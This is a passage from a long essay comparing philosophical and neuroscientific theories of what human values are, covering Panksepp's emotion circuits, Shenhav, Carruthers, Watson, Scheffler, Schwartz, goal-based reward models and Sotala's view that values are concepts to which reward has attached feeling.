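| LUST | Courtship and mating | Anterior and ventromedial hypothalamus |
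| CARE | Looking after the young | Ventromedial hypothalamus, oxytocin system |
| PANIC/GRIEF | Distress at separation | Periaqueductal grey, ventral septal area, anterior cingulate |
| PLAY | Play-fighting and bonding | Midline thalamus, though less certainly |

Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers pass a weak current through an electrode in an animal's brain. In *Cross species affective neuroscience decoding of the primal affective experiences of humans*, Panksepp reports that this easily produces strong emotional behaviour, mainly when the electrode is in evolutionarily old regions below the cortex. The circuits involved are in corresponding places in every vertebrate tested.

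A current that makes an animal attack might trigger only a reflex, though, without any feeling. Experimenters therefore let the animal control the current. According to Open University teaching material, they treat switching it on as evidence that the region contributes to a positive emotion, and avoiding it as evidence of a negative one. In *Subcortical Sources of our Cross-Species Emotional Feelings and Psychiatric Implications*, Panksepp cites a 1973 experiment in which animals that had lost their neocortex at birth still stimulated their own SEEKING system. He concludes that feelings arise directly in the deep circuits and don't depend on the cortex registering their activity. Panksepp (2010) says the cortex comes to regulate these emotions as the animal matures.

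If he is right, an animal can have basic values with almost no understanding of what is rewarding. A rat that keeps switching on a current need not represent any object as good, so it may not even represent outcomes.

Sarma and Hay propose that human values combine mammalian values, human cognition and several thousand years of social and cultural history. The customs around preparing food are one of their examples of what history adds. They wanted to give AI systems a reasonable first estimate of what people value, which the systems would refine by observing what people do. They also suspect that many apparent conflicts between values are conflicts between ways of satisfying them. For example, if one friend wants to go to an Indian restaurant and the other to an Italian one, the first may just want spicy food and the second noodles, so a Thai restaurant would suit both.

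The proposal is informal and doesn't explain how the three ingredients combine. A pacifist and a soldier both have CARE and RAGE, so the difference in their values must come largely from what they think and how they grew up. The ingredients other than feelings therefore seem to explain much of people's personal values. Another version, in *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (Sarma, Safron and Hay, 2018), adds a layer of rewards that humans have elaborated, such as belonging to a family, telling stories and giving gifts. This narrows the gap between mammalian feeling and human culture, but the seven systems then explain less by themselves.

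### The dispute over the circuits

The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett rejects Panksepp's interpretation of these experiments. On the *Jaak Panksepp* page of the website for her book *How Emotions Are Made*, she writes that he invited people to commit the "mental inference fallacy", which is to see a behaviour and assume that a particular mental state caused it. She also argues that stimulation studies in people and other animals do not support the emotion circuits he proposed. She quotes Elliot Valenstein, an authority on brain stimulation, who warned against the impression that an electrode in a given place will inevitably produce a given behaviour. If the results vary between animals or occasions, it is harder to argue that the electrode is stimulating a circuit for one emotion.

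Joseph LeDoux bases a narrower objection on the distinction he draws in *As soon as there was life, there was danger* between defensive circuits and the conscious feeling of fear. Some newer anatomical findings fit this distinction. In *Emotion, motivation, decision-making, the orbitofrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex, and the amygdala*, Rolls (2023) reports that the human amygdala has only weak connections back to the cortex. He links the amygdala to freezing and to bodily responses such as changes in heart rate, and the OFC to the emotions that people can report. This counts against Panksepp's view, which placed the feeling of fear in circuits that include the amygdala.

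In *Neurologizing the Psychology of Affects*, a reply to Barrett's 2006 paper, Panksepp (2007) defends his view by arguing that she left out much of the relevant data. He points to experiments on place preference, in which the experimenter stimulates an animal in one compartment but not in another, and later lets it choose between them with the current off. Animals return to places where they received some kinds of stimulation and avoid places where they received others. He considers this the best measure of how the stimulation felt.

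These experiments show that the current does more than trigger a reflex, because the animal remembers something and acts on it later. They also show that the stimulation was a reward or a punishment, but only in the sense that the animal will seek or avoid it. LeDoux can accept all of this and still doubt that the animal felt anything, and the same results would fit Schroeder's theory equally well. Place preference also cannot show that there are seven systems, because an animal that returns to where it felt playful behaves much like one that returns to where it felt tender. The case for separate feelings therefore depends on the different behaviours that the current produces, and Barrett and Valenstein question that evidence.

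Under Rolls's definition of emotion in terms of rewards and punishers, some of the seven emotions may not need circuits of their own. Losing a reward can cause anger if the animal can do something about it and sadness if it can't, so RAGE and GRIEF could both come from the same loss. But Rolls also thinks there may be about a hundred innate rewards and punishers, including a good reputation and solving an intellectual problem, each with its own kind of feeling. The disagreement is partly about how to count emotions, so more stimulation experiments may not settle it.

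The findings may also not hold up if other laboratories repeat them. Sarma, Hay and Safron (2017), in *AI Safety and Reproducibility*, note that replication projects have found "astonishingly low rates of reproducibility" in several sciences. They propose a special effort to repeat the most important studies on human values, starting with those behind theories of emotion. They also cite Barrett's suggestion that much of this literature rests on unreliable methods and questionable interpretations. Their 2018 paper calls reproducibility a key obstacle and describes a project to collect candidate studies.

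Their concern is general, and they don't report any failed attempts to repeat Panksepp's main experiments. Replication would also help with only part of the problem, and they acknowledge that it suits only some of the results. If ten laboratories confirmed that rats return to a compartment, Barrett and Panksepp could still disagree about what the rats felt there.

### Shenhav's affective gradient

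Most models of choice assume that the brain calculates a "cold" estimate of value, without feeling, and that feelings influence this estimate or compete with it. Shenhav (2024) argues in *The affective gradient hypothesis* that affect is the only form of value that drives action. His theory covers feelings of every kind, so it doesn't depend on Panksepp's list.

His main example is a researcher with a grant deadline. She has several possible states in mind, such as submitting the application, missing the deadline and winning the grant. Each carries some feeling, just as a remembered or present event does. The feeling comes whether a calendar alert brings the state to mind or she thinks of it deliberately. She is also getting hungry and wondering what is in a new email. The more vivid, likely or immediate a state seems, the more its feeling counts. Winning the grant might be wonderful, but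 it is remote and uncertain, so the prospect of missing the deadline may do more to keep her at her desk.

Each action she could take makes some of these states more likely and others less likely. Writing improves her chance of submitting on time, opening the email ends the uncertainty, and eating lunch ends the hunger. The "gradient" is how her expected feelings would change if she did more of each action, and she moves in the direction that improves them.

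Some invented numbers, which are not Shenhav's, show how this could work. Suppose submitting would feel like +5, missing the deadline would feel like −8, and another hour of writing would raise her chance of submitting from 0.6 to 0.7. Her expected feeling would rise from −0.2 to 1.1, a gain of 1.3. If she expects a gain of 1 from reading the email, she keeps writing. If a second message arrives and that expected gain rises to 2, she opens her inbox. This calculation puts all her feelings on a common scale. Shenhav allows that the brain might do this but doesn't think it has to, since each feeling could influence the available actions directly.

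Shenhav thinks cold value is unnecessary partly because nobody has explained where it would come from. If the brain calculates it independently of feeling, the brain needs another way to tell good outcomes from bad ones, and a way to weigh the two kinds of value against each other. If cold value comes from past feelings, some process has to turn the enjoyment of meals, films and partners into a number with no feeling in it. Shenhav admits that these puzzles may have solutions, but he thinks it is simpler to assume that feelings themselves serve as values.

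He also thinks that standard models take people's goals for granted. Suppose an experimenter asks a volunteer to choose between sushi and tacos. A standard model can explain why the volunteer picks sushi, but it assumes that the volunteer wants to do the task rather than press buttons at random or walk out. Shenhav compares goals in these models to middle managers with no chief executive. In his account, the volunteer stays because they expect that doing the task badly would feel worse than doing it well, and what we call a goal is the result of many such expectations.

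The direct evidence is less decisive. Shenhav cites experiments in which people's feelings predicted their choices better than the objective size of the rewards did. But as he recognises, theories that treat feelings as just one input to a separate estimate of value predict the same result. For now, the main argument for his hypothesis is its simplicity.

The hypothesis also leaves a large role for understanding. The researcher can't dread missing the deadline unless she knows what a deadline is and what would happen if she missed it. Her knowledge determines which future states she can imagine, and therefore which feelings can move her. So the hypothesis requires at least outcome representation, and often much more. Shenhav leaves open how particular states come to carry particular feelings. Theories of how feeling attaches to concepts try to answer that question.

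### How a feeling could represent value

Shenhav takes it as basic that feelings are evaluative, while Carruthers tries to explain how they could be. In *Valence and Value* (2018), he argues that valence is a single natural kind, present in every pain, pleasure, emotion, mood and felt desire. In *On Valence* (2023), he describes what else such states contain. When a hiker meets a grizzly bear, her brain's appraisal of the situation sets off changes in her body, an urge to run and negative valence. Neither the urge nor the valence has to cause the other.

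One reason to think valence is a single kind is that people can compare very different things by how pleasant they seem, such as an evening at the cinema and an evening in a restaurant. Another is that overlapping brain regions respond to food and to money, and to real and imagined pleasures. But Carruthers also reports that positive and negative valence depend on largely separate networks, so they may be two kinds of signal that the brain can compare. *Is valence a unitary and amodal natural kind?* (2026), a conference abstract, describes widespread disagreement about the nature of valence.

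Carruthers explains how valence represents value by comparing it to the sense of number. Someone who glances at two flocks of birds can see which is larger without counting. Babies and many animals can do this too, although they have no concept of number. He thinks the hiker's fear similarly gives her an impression of how bad the bear's approach is, and that an animal with no concept of badness could have the same impression.

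Carruthers argues that valence represents value and is not just a sensation. Evolution has made some things pleasant or unpleasant from birth, such as food when one is hungry or signs of contempt from other people, and these things affected our ancestors' chances of surviving and reproducing. Learning extends the feelings to whatever predicts these things. Pleasure and displeasure therefore carry information about what Carruthers calls adaptive value, which is why using them to choose and learn generally works. According to the theories of representation that he favours, a signal represents whatever it carries information about, if that information explains why the brain uses the signal as it does. He concludes that valence represents adaptive value.

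If feelings represent something, they can also be wrong. Carruthers describes someone who eats a chicken salad, wakes up vomiting and can't bear the thought of chicken for weeks. If a virus caused the illness, the disgust represents chicken as bad when it is harmless. A feeling can also differ from a judgement about the same thing. In an example Carruthers takes from his opponents, a trainee doctor and an experienced one see a terrible injury. Both judge it to be bad, but only the trainee finds it unpleasant to look at.

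In *Pleasure and Desire*, Carruthers (2025) applies this idea to desire, which he defines as a representation of an action or outcome with pleasure built into it. Desires, like beliefs, can therefore be correct or incorrect. This helps explain the smoker, whose pleasure at the thought of a cigarette represents smoking as good even though it is bad for survival.

Adaptive value is a less convincing standard of correctness for personal values. A nun may take deep pleasure in a life of celibacy and service, which does nothing for her own reproduction. If her pleasure represents adaptive value, it is probably mistaken, yet it would be odd to tell her she is wrong about what matters. Even if evolution explains why humans have such feelings, adaptive value may not be the right standard for judging them.

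### Commands, forecasts and evaluations

The main alternative to Carruthers's theory is that valence is a command. Luca Barlassina and Max Hayward developed the version he criticises, in which a pleasant experience carries the instruction "more of me!" and an unpleasant one "less of me!" Carruthers objects that people often can't help looking at a gruesome accident, though a command to have less of the experience should make them look away. He argues that their wanting to know more makes sense if the feeling indicates that something bad is happening. In *The informational profile of valence*, Martínez and Barlassina (2026) also apply a theory of representation to the role of pleasant and unpleasant states, but they conclude that these states are commands.

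The answer affects whether people can value anything other than their own experiences. Carruthers points out that if valence drives all decisions and is a command about experience, every decision aims at getting some experience for oneself. According to the publisher's description of his book *Human Motives* on the bookseller Akademika's site, he holds instead that pleasure represents its object as good, so people can act out of real concern for others or from a sense of duty.

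Shenhav's wording is harder to classify. Suppose someone finds a wallet and has a pill that would remove any guilt about keeping it. If people choose whatever they expect will make them feel best afterwards, taking the pill and keeping the money looks at least as good as returning the wallet. For Carruthers, the choice depends on how the outcome seems now. The thought of the owner going without the money can seem bad whatever the finder would feel later, and the pill doesn't change that. Shenhav could reply that imagining oneself with the pill and the stolen money also feels bad. But then the choice depends on a present feeling about an outcome rather than a forecast of later feelings, which brings his theory much closer to Carruthers's.

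Panksepp and Carruthers disagree about how many kinds of feeling motivate behavior. Panksepp holds that a mother's tenderness and a hungry dog's eagerness come from different brain systems and differ in kind. Carruthers holds that they share positive valence, which is what matters when the brain compares options, but differ in their bodily effects and in the actions they prompt. He also allows that some urges arise without valence, which is how he explains why animals sometimes want something without liking it.

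Panksepp and Carruthers also differ about consciousness. Panksepp was trying to explain felt experience, while Carruthers thinks pleasure can be unconscious and gives the example of signals that reach the brain from sugar and fat in the gut. For pleasures like these, the view that values are feelings is hard to distinguish from Schroeder's view that values depend on reward signals.

### Calm commitments

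An accountant may keep honest books for forty years and hardly ever feel anything about it. If values are feelings, it seems either she doesn't value honesty or her feeling about it is very hard to detect.

Shenhav replies that this objection treats feelings as strong and rare. He counts mild and nearly neutral feelings as affect, along with momentary ones, such as the worry that you forgot to bring your coffee to work. The accountant might feel briefly uneasy at the thought of a false entry, and that could be enough. Some of her bookkeeping may also be habit, which his hypothesis doesn't cover.

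If even a neutral state counts as affect, it is hard to imagine a decision that would refute Shenhav's hypothesis. To test it, researchers would have to measure expected feelings independently of choices, for instance from people's reports, bodily responses and brain activity, and look for deliberate choices that no such feeling could explain. Shenhav lists as an open question how far people can follow rules or pursue goals without affect. One way to find out is to study people who have lost much of their emotional response after damage to the frontal lobes.

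In *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, the philosopher Declan Smithies suggests another way to reconcile calm commitments with feeling. He proposes that wanting something means being disposed to feel pleasure when you imagine it, or displeasure when you imagine not having it. The accountant can then value honesty while she is asleep or thinking about lunch, as long as the thought of cheating would bother her. The theory can also explain cases like Schroeder's depressed father. In one of Smithies's examples, a depressed woman wants to keep watching a game on television although she is too numb to enjoy it. He says that her depression blocks the feeling without removing the disposition. His theory makes standing desires easier to understand, but it helps Shenhav less, because a feeling that never occurs can't drive an action.

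In *A Domain-General Adaptation for Tribal Value-Acquisition*, Carruthers suggests how moral commitments come to involve feeling. He notes that young children quickly learn their group's rules and protest when other children break them. He thinks they learn the rules too fast for ordinary reward learning to explain. His hypothesis is that believing an act is forbidden directly makes it feel bad, so that children come to value keeping the rule for its own sake.

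If so, the accountant's feeling about fraud began with a belief about what people must not do. A feeling can also remain after the belief is gone. Someone who grew up believing that eating pork is wrong may give up the belief and still feel disgust at the thought of a ham sandwich. If values are feelings, that person still values avoiding pork, but many people in this position would say that they don't, and that the disgust is just left over from childhood.

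## The view that values need concepts and goals

In *Free Agency* (1975), the philosopher Gary Watson describes a case much like the disgust at ham that outlasts the belief behind it. Someone raised to believe they should never divorce may still recoil from divorce as an adult, while seeing no reason to stay in their own marriage. On Watson's view, valuing something involves judging it good. He counts the aversion as a desire because it moves the person, but not as a value, because the person no longer judges divorce to be bad. Some psychologists and computational neuroscientists hold a related view. They argue that what counts as a reward depends on a person's goals, so a theory of value has to explain goals before it can explain rewards.

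### Wanting without valuing

Watson wanted to explain how people can act intentionally but not freely, as kleptomaniacs seem to. His explanation depends on cases in which people want what they do not value. A mother has a sudden urge to drown her screaming baby in the bath. A squash player who is losing badly wants to smash his racquet into his opponent's face. Both want to do something they see no good in, not even a good that the harm outweighs.

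People can also have lasting desires for things they don't value. Watson compares two men who give up sex. One has decided that celibacy will give him the most fulfilling life, but he still regards giving up sex as a real loss. The other believes that his sexual desires are the work of the devil, and he thinks he loses nothing. Both want sex, but only the first man values it. More often, people value what they want, but less strongly than they want it. A smoker may see something good in an after-dinner cigarette and smoke it despite thinking that health matters far more.

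Watson takes the underlying idea from Plato and contrasts it with David Hume's. For Hume, reason works out what is true and how to get what one wants, but the wants come from elsewhere. In decision-theoretic terms, reason calculates the probabilities and desire supplies the initial value of each outcome. For Plato, reason also sets those initial values, so judging something good is a way of wanting it. If Plato is right, judgement helps determine what is valuable, a role that belongs to the reward function in reinforcement learning.

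Watson suggests that a person's values are the principles and ends they would describe, "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment", as making up a good, fulfilling and defensible life. He admits that few people have such a tidy set, though most have long-term aims and principles they are willing to defend. Values must also have some influence on behaviour. If a supposed value never inclined someone to act, even in suitable circumstances, that would be evidence that they didn't hold it.

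Harry Frankfurt had proposed an account that uses only desires and leaves out these judgements. It depends on which of their desires people want to act on. A reluctant addict, for example, wants the drug but also wants not to act on that desire. Watson replies that this second desire is still just a desire, so it conflicts with the first without giving the person a reason to side with it. Frankfurt says that a decisive commitment resolves the conflict, but then the commitment explains which desire the person sides with, and the ranking of desires adds nothing to the explanation. Watson also thinks that people usually begin by asking which course of action is most worth taking, rather than which desire to act on, and that they can come to value something they had never wanted before.

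Appetite still plays a large part in Watson's account. People value dining partly because they get hungry, and many would feel a loss if they never felt hungry again and lived on tasteless capsules. Someone who had never had an appetite couldn't fully understand why. Valuing pleasures of this sort therefore takes appetite as well as judgement.

Watson assumes that animals make no such judgements. *Gary Watson*, an Oxford University Press study page for students, raises the worry that his account of free agency also sets too high a standard for children and people with Alzheimer's disease. The same worry applies to valuing. A woman with dementia may no longer be able to say what makes a life good, but if she gets upset whenever someone else pays her share of the bill, she still seems to value fairness.

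### Belief, emotion and reasons together

In 1987 Watson decided that he had confused valuing with judging good. His reason, quoted in Kubala's *Valuing and Believing Valuable* (2017), was that "judging good has no invariable connection with motivation". Plenty of people, for example, judge the Icelandic sagas to be great literature but don't care about them. Kubala adds that a person can judge any number of things valuable but doesn't have enough time and feeling to value them all.

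Samuel Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, describes valuing as a cluster of attitudes, only one of which is a judgement. A woman who values opera believes that it is valuable. She is also prone to emotions about it, such as delight at a finale or disappointment at a cancellation, and those emotions feel appropriate to her. She treats facts about opera as reasons, for instance for keeping Friday evening free. Scheffler told the magazine 3:AM that this account rules out theories on which valuing is simply a kind of desire or belief. It also explains the former believer's leftover disgust at ham, which no longer feels merited to the former believer.

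Scheffler asks readers to suppose that they will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after they die. He expects few people would be indifferent, even though they would never experience the collision. If so, people value more than their own experiences. He also expects many cancer researchers would lose heart, because a cure would come too late or help people only briefly. They would see less reason to go to the laboratory, feel less excited about results, and perhaps doubt that the work was worthwhile.

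Scheffler admits that these are conjectures about how people would react. If he is right, a belief about the future can weaken a value while a person's past rewards stay the same. A habit would not respond to such a belief, but a forecast could if the brain represents what the research is for. The example is therefore clearer evidence that values require understanding than that they require endorsement.

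Kubala thinks that Scheffler's first condition, the belief that the thing is valuable, is unnecessary. His example is Rafael, who considers professional football a waste of time. While living in Munich during the 2008 European Cup, Rafael starts watching matches in pubs and learning about the players. When Germany loses the final, he is disappointed and feels that his disappointment is appropriate, but he still says that football isn't a worthy pursuit. One could object that Rafael values only the excitement of the tournament. Kubala suggests testing this by seeing whether he keeps watching after it ends. One could also object that Rafael believes football is valuable without realising it, but the only evidence for this belief would be his feelings and behaviour, which would then be more basic than the belief.

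The example is persuasive about caring but less so about personal values, because Rafael would not list football among the important things in life. It would be much stranger for someone to feel bad about every lie and still say that honesty is not important in life.

### How values fit together

Shalom Schwartz, in *Understanding values*, describes values as beliefs that are inseparable from feeling and that refer to desirable goals. He calls these goals "trans-situational", meaning that they apply across the different parts of life. Honesty, for example, applies at work, at home and among strangers, unlike a rule about queueing, which applies only to queues. People also rank their values, and the order differs from person to person. Two sisters may both value security and excitement, but one may give up a safe job to travel because she ranks excitement higher.

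Schwartz arranges his ten values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. The chapter *Schwartz Value Theory* summarises the circle as two main conflicts. In the first, power, achievement and hedonism, which promote the self, oppose benevolence and universalism, which extend concern to others. In the second, self-direction and stimulation, which favour change, oppose tradition, conformity and security. A manager who takes credit for a colleague's idea may gain both power and a sense of achievement, but can hardly do it out of benevolence. Researchers have tested this arrangement in many countries and developed five types of instrument for measuring the ten values.

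Pleasure is one value among ten in this scheme. A person can enjoy good food as much as anyone and still rank hedonism near the bottom, which is hard to explain if valuing something is the same as taking pleasure in it. The circular arrangement of the values is weaker evidence against a reward theory. Power and benevolence conflict in practice almost everywhere, so people in many countries might learn the same oppositions from the consequences of their actions. The questionnaires also record only how people rank their values when they answer, and don't measure what motivates them later.

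### When the goal determines the reward

Nothing in the environment comes with a value attached, so an animal's brain has to determine what the taste of an apple is worth. In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield (2019) call this the "reward paradox". Evolution has presumably set the value of food to a hungry animal, but it can't have provided for every case in which that value changes. A hamburger is worth less, for example, to a committed vegetarian or to someone nervous before an exam.

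Juechems and Summerfield extend Keramati and Gutkin's homeostatic model beyond the body. They propose that people also learn set points for things like financial stability, professional status and moral worth. Reward is then the reduction in a person's overall distance from these and the bodily set points. If distance works as it does in ordinary geometry, it is the square root of the sum of the squared gaps between the person's current state and each set point.

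Suppose a hospital offers a nurse a year of extra night shifts. They would raise her savings from £2,000 to £5,000 and cut her free evenings from six a week to two. She wants to keep all six evenings, and each one she loses matters as much to her as each £1,000 she falls short of her savings goal. The table shows the result for two possible savings goals.

| Savings goal | Distance before | Distance after | Reward |
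|---|---|---|---|
| £8,000 for a wedding | √(6² + 0²) = 6 | √(3² + 4²) = 5 | 1 |
| £5,000 for a used car | √(3² + 0²) = 3 | √(0² + 4²) = 4 | −1 |

The nurse, her past and the shifts are the same in both rows, yet the offer is good news if she is planning a wedding and bad news if she wants a car. Nobody could tell which from a record of what she had found rewarding before. A defender of standard reinforcement learning could treat her goal as part of her situation and have the brain learn a separate value for each combination of goal and offer, which the mathematics allows. Juechems and Summerfield object that moods and moral attitudes are hard to treat as features of an external environment, and in any case her goal would still explain why the offer's value changes.

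Goals may also make long-term choices manageable. A schoolgirl would never finish choosing a career if she had to compare the rewards of every possible future. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that she first sets a goal, such as becoming a lawyer, and then prefers whatever brings her closer to it. She studies for her exams because law schools require good marks, and the exams affect whether she goes out with friends.

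Juechems and Summerfield cite New York taxi drivers as evidence that people can have set points even for money. The drivers tended to go home once they had earned a fixed amount, even on days when customers were plentiful. This suggests that they had a daily target, but it doesn't show that they would have experienced a windfall beyond it as a punishment. Juechems and Summerfield also accept that people do some things just because they like them, such as taking another bite of dessert when they are full.

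Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, go further and define reward as a signal of how well one is doing at one's current goal. In their first example, from Roald Dahl's *Matilda*, Bruce Bogtrotter steals a slice of chocolate cake and enjoys it. His headmistress then makes him eat a whole cake, which soon sickens him, until the other children start to cheer and he finishes it in triumph. In their other example, two skiers are on the same slope, one looking for friends and the other racing, so they notice different things, consider different moves and find different outcomes rewarding. Evidence from real sport supports this, as marathon runners' satisfaction depends on the times they had set themselves.

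These examples show that goals can change how rewarding an outcome is. Molinaro and Collins's definition implies something stronger, that every reward depends on a goal. This holds only because they use "goal" very broadly, to include the body's ideal level of water as well as the ambition to become a doctor. In this sense a thirsty rat has a goal too, and having one doesn't require any concepts. They also leave open how the brain turns reaching a goal into a reward signal.

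### Values that people derive from other values

In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025) argues that people derive many of their values from other values, which makes it possible to infer values without observing them. He uses "value" broadly enough to include ordinary preferences. For example, he is sure that Emmanuel Macron's cousin does not want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight, though he has never met the cousin. He infers this from other preferences that nearly everyone has, such as wanting to stay healthy. De Font-Reaulx would like AI systems to make the same kind of inference, since they will never see how people react to most of what they care about.

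His main example is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccine. Being vaccinated is not rewarding in itself. She values it because she values not having flu and believes that the vaccine makes flu less likely. The general formula is:

V(o) = r(o) + Impact(o, x₁) + Impact(o, x₂) + …

Here r(o) is what the outcome is worth for its own sake, and each Impact is how much the outcome changes the expected value of something else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that flu is worth −10 to Miriam, staying well is worth 0, and the sore arm is worth −0.2. If the vaccine cuts her chance of flu from 0.20 to 0.08, her expected value from flu rises from −2 to −0.8, so the impact is 1.2 and the vaccine is worth 1.0 overall. If she then learns that she is already immune, the impact falls to 0, the vaccine is worth −0.2, and she changes her mind at once, without another injection or bout of flu.

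Miriam's past rewards would predict the wrong choice. Earlier injections hurt her arm, and a simple learner could not record their benefit, because the benefit was an illness that never came. This counts against explaining values by past rewards alone, but not against reinforcement learning in general, because some versions plan with a model of what leads to what. De Font-Reaulx says such versions could represent Miriam's reasoning, though his account is still based on a reward function. He quotes Hume, who observed that a man exercises for his health and wants health because sickness is painful, but can give no reason for hating pain.

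The formula covers only causes and effects, but people also derive values by applying general ideas to new cases. A woman who cares about fairness will object to a rigged raffle because rigging it is unfair, whether or not it leads to further unfairness. People who endorse a value apply it in this way, and no Impact term represents that step. If honesty were valuable only for its effects, an accountant who was certain that a particular fraud would do no harm would have no reason to be honest. Many people who value honesty think she would still have a reason.

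### How much understanding each view requires

These authors differ a good deal in what they mean by understanding. The table sorts them by the weakest reading that would satisfy each.

| Source | What the view requires | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Juechems and Summerfield | A set point and a measure of the distance from it | Outcome representation |
| Molinaro and Collins | A representation of a future state that one is motivated to reach | Outcome representation |
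| De Font-Reaulx | Beliefs about what a thing leads to | Grasp, except for the most basic values |
| Schwartz | A belief that a goal is desirable across situations | Endorsement |
| Watson | A judgement about what makes a life good | Endorsement |
| Scheffler | A belief that the thing is valuable, with emotions that feel merited | Endorsement |

Juechems and Summerfield belong at the weak end because they compare pursuing a goal to how honeybees find their way home. On one prominent theory, a bee stores a view of its base and then moves to make what it sees more like that view. But some of the human set points they propose require much more. Nobody could measure their distance from "moral worth" without some idea of what moral worth is. Molinaro and Collins's examples also differ in how much they require. A mouse that runs faster as it nears food only needs to represent the outcome, while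 a student who chooses medicine for the salary has to know what a salary can buy.

The laboratory evidence therefore best supports the least demanding requirement. The case for requiring endorsement depends mainly on examples and on a decision to use the word "value" only for what people would defend on reflection. Schwartz's questionnaires come closest to measuring endorsement, but a person can rate equality as very important without ever applying it to a new case.

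### Who chooses the goals

If the current goal determines what is rewarding, something has to select the goal. On the standard reinforcement learning account, people choose goals for the rewards they expect. Juechems and Summerfield define reward as progress towards a goal, so they acknowledge that this explanation would be circular for them. Shenhav instead proposes that people choose goals based on how they expect to feel.

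In *Unraveling the Mysteries of Motivation*, O'Reilly (2020) describes how the brain might link biological needs to goals. He divides a goal into an outcome, a plan for reaching it, and an estimate of whether it is worth the effort. He assigns the outcome to the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) and the neighbouring ventromedial prefrontal cortex. Signals from the amygdala and hypothalamus converge on the OFC. O'Reilly concludes that goals are not arbitrary, because biological needs, including social connection, ultimately drive them. On this account, the reward systems come first, and concepts only give people more ways to satisfy them.

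One reply is that people reason their way from simple needs to complex goals. Hunger gives someone a reason to earn money, and earning money gives them a reason to train for a profession. This reply avoids the circularity, but only by granting that the chain starts from something rewarding in itself. Another reply is that people take goals from friends, parents and advertisers. That leaves open why they copy some people and not others, and O'Reilly could answer that belonging is itself a reward.

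Molinaro and Collins accept the circle and argue that it describes something real. For example, a girl takes up the violin because her brother plays. Playing a tune correctly is now rewarding, which makes her more likely to choose the violin again and to set herself harder pieces. They think specific interests may develop this way, and that addiction occurs when a drug boosts the reward and the goal of getting the drug keeps returning. The circle is not a logical problem when it is spread over time, because today's goal depends on yesterday's rewards, which depended on an earlier goal. They add that people tend to choose tasks on which they are improving and to move on to harder ones. That could explain how people choose goals that serve no bodily need, though improvement may simply be another reward.

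O'Reilly himself gives a reason to doubt that the same process selects a goal and controls it afterwards. People put off writing a report, then find it isn't so bad once they start. They also keep watching a television series long after they stop caring how it ends. He infers that the brain evaluates goals differently when choosing them than when pursuing them. An adopted goal can therefore make the steps toward it rewarding even after the reason for adopting it has gone.

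In 1975 Watson would have said that judgement needs no help from reward, because anyone who judges something good already wants it. He pointed out that people can reject one of their goals only from the standpoint of others that they keep, so they can revise their goals without appealing to anything outside them. But after he changed his mind in 1987, he could no longer rely on the link between judging and wanting. Something else has to explain why one reader of the Icelandic sagas is gripped while another merely agrees that they are great, and feeling is the obvious candidate.

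So the objection succeeds against anyone who wants to replace rewards with goals, but it doesn't show that rewards are enough. Two medical students may enjoy the same lectures and take the same pleasure in their marks, while the first is studying to cure people and the second to please her father. If her father dies, the second may leave medicine and the first will stay, though no one could have told them apart by their rewards up to that day.

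## The view that values are concepts to which past reward has attached feeling

The two medical students may have had the same rewards but learned to connect them with different ideas, one with curing people and the other with pleasing her father. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) uses connections of this kind to define values, proposing that they are "concepts which abstract over situations in which we've previously received rewards". Thinking of such a concept comes to feel good or bad, and people value what it represents for its own sake. For example, a woman whose friends have often cheered her up may come to value friendship itself, even with a friend who is too ill to be much company.

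Steven Byrnes, a physicist who turned to AI safety, gives a similar but more detailed account of motivation. Both men wrote with machine learning in mind, but their claims about people have to be judged on evidence from humans.

### Why preferences are not enough

Economists can treat a preference as a black box that turns the state of a person and the world into a choice. This lets them predict behaviour without knowing anyone's reasons. Sotala thinks this account leaves out too much to serve as a definition of values. In a task called Less Is More, a child sees a tray of five treats and a tray of two, and receives the tray she does not point at. Three-year-olds often point at the five treats even though they understand the rule. A definition based on choices alone would imply that they prefer two treats to five, which is hard to believe.

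Reasons also matter when circumstances change. American law once held that landowners controlled everything above their land to an indefinite height. After the invention of the aeroplane, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. Sotala suggests that the change seemed acceptable because it made air travel possible while taking away little of what people wanted from owning land. Someone who knew only that people preferred unlimited ownership couldn't tell this, because they wouldn't know what people wanted the ownership for.

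### From rewards to concepts

Nobody meets exactly the same situation twice, so a learner has to group situations in which it should predict the same reward. Suppose a girl gets a hug worth 10 whenever she reaches her grandmother, and that the garden, hall, stairs and landing are each one step away. The four places look different, but all have a learned value of 10, while a place one step further away has a value of 9 if the discount factor γ is 0.9. It would help the girl to form a single concept that covers all four places, something like "nearly at Grandma's side".

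Sotala's evidence that learners form such groups comes from a program that DeepMind trained in 2015 to play 49 Atari games. In Space Invaders, the program often had similar internal representations for screens with similar values, even when the screens looked different. But DeepMind had trained it to estimate value from those representations, so some grouping by value was to be expected. The result shows that the idea can work, but it doesn't show that human concepts form this way.

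Sotala suggests that emotions also help people learn which situations to treat as alike. Losing a first love and losing a treasured toy have nothing physical in common, but both cause sadness because the person appraises both as the loss of something valued.

Sotala loosely defines a concept as a point or region in a space of representations, and he thinks the Atari program had a primitive version of such a space. His definition therefore requires outcome representation but not grasp, so the girl need not know what makes her grandmother's company good for her.

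Sotala distinguishes intrinsic values, which would survive the loss of the original reward, from instrumental ones, which would not. A retired waiter may still hate being late decades after his last strict manager, but no longer care about the tip jar. Sotala doesn't explain why some concepts keep their appeal and others lose it. The same problem arises with the rats that kept pressing a lever for a cue without food, since they might have come to value the cue for its own sake or merely still expected it to bring food.

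### Why feeling might carry the value

Sotala suggests that the mind represents a concept's learned value at least partly through affect. He cites a study in which high-school students' feelings about images of health-related behaviours predicted how much they engaged in those behaviours. In a survey of American adults, feelings about nuclear power predicted support for it independently of people's general worldview. These findings are only correlations, and a student may feel better about smoking because they already smoke.

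A better argument is that affect changes in the ways that learned value should. It depends on a person's state, so someone out alone at night may suddenly find a familiar street unpleasant. Similarly, rats that are short of salt come to want and like a taste they normally avoid. Affect also spreads from an event to whatever leads up to it. A man who fears snakes turns down a trip to the zoo. Later he gets anxious about any occasion where someone might suggest the zoo, and then about whatever might lead to such an occasion. The prediction-error formula passes value back to earlier cues in a similar way.

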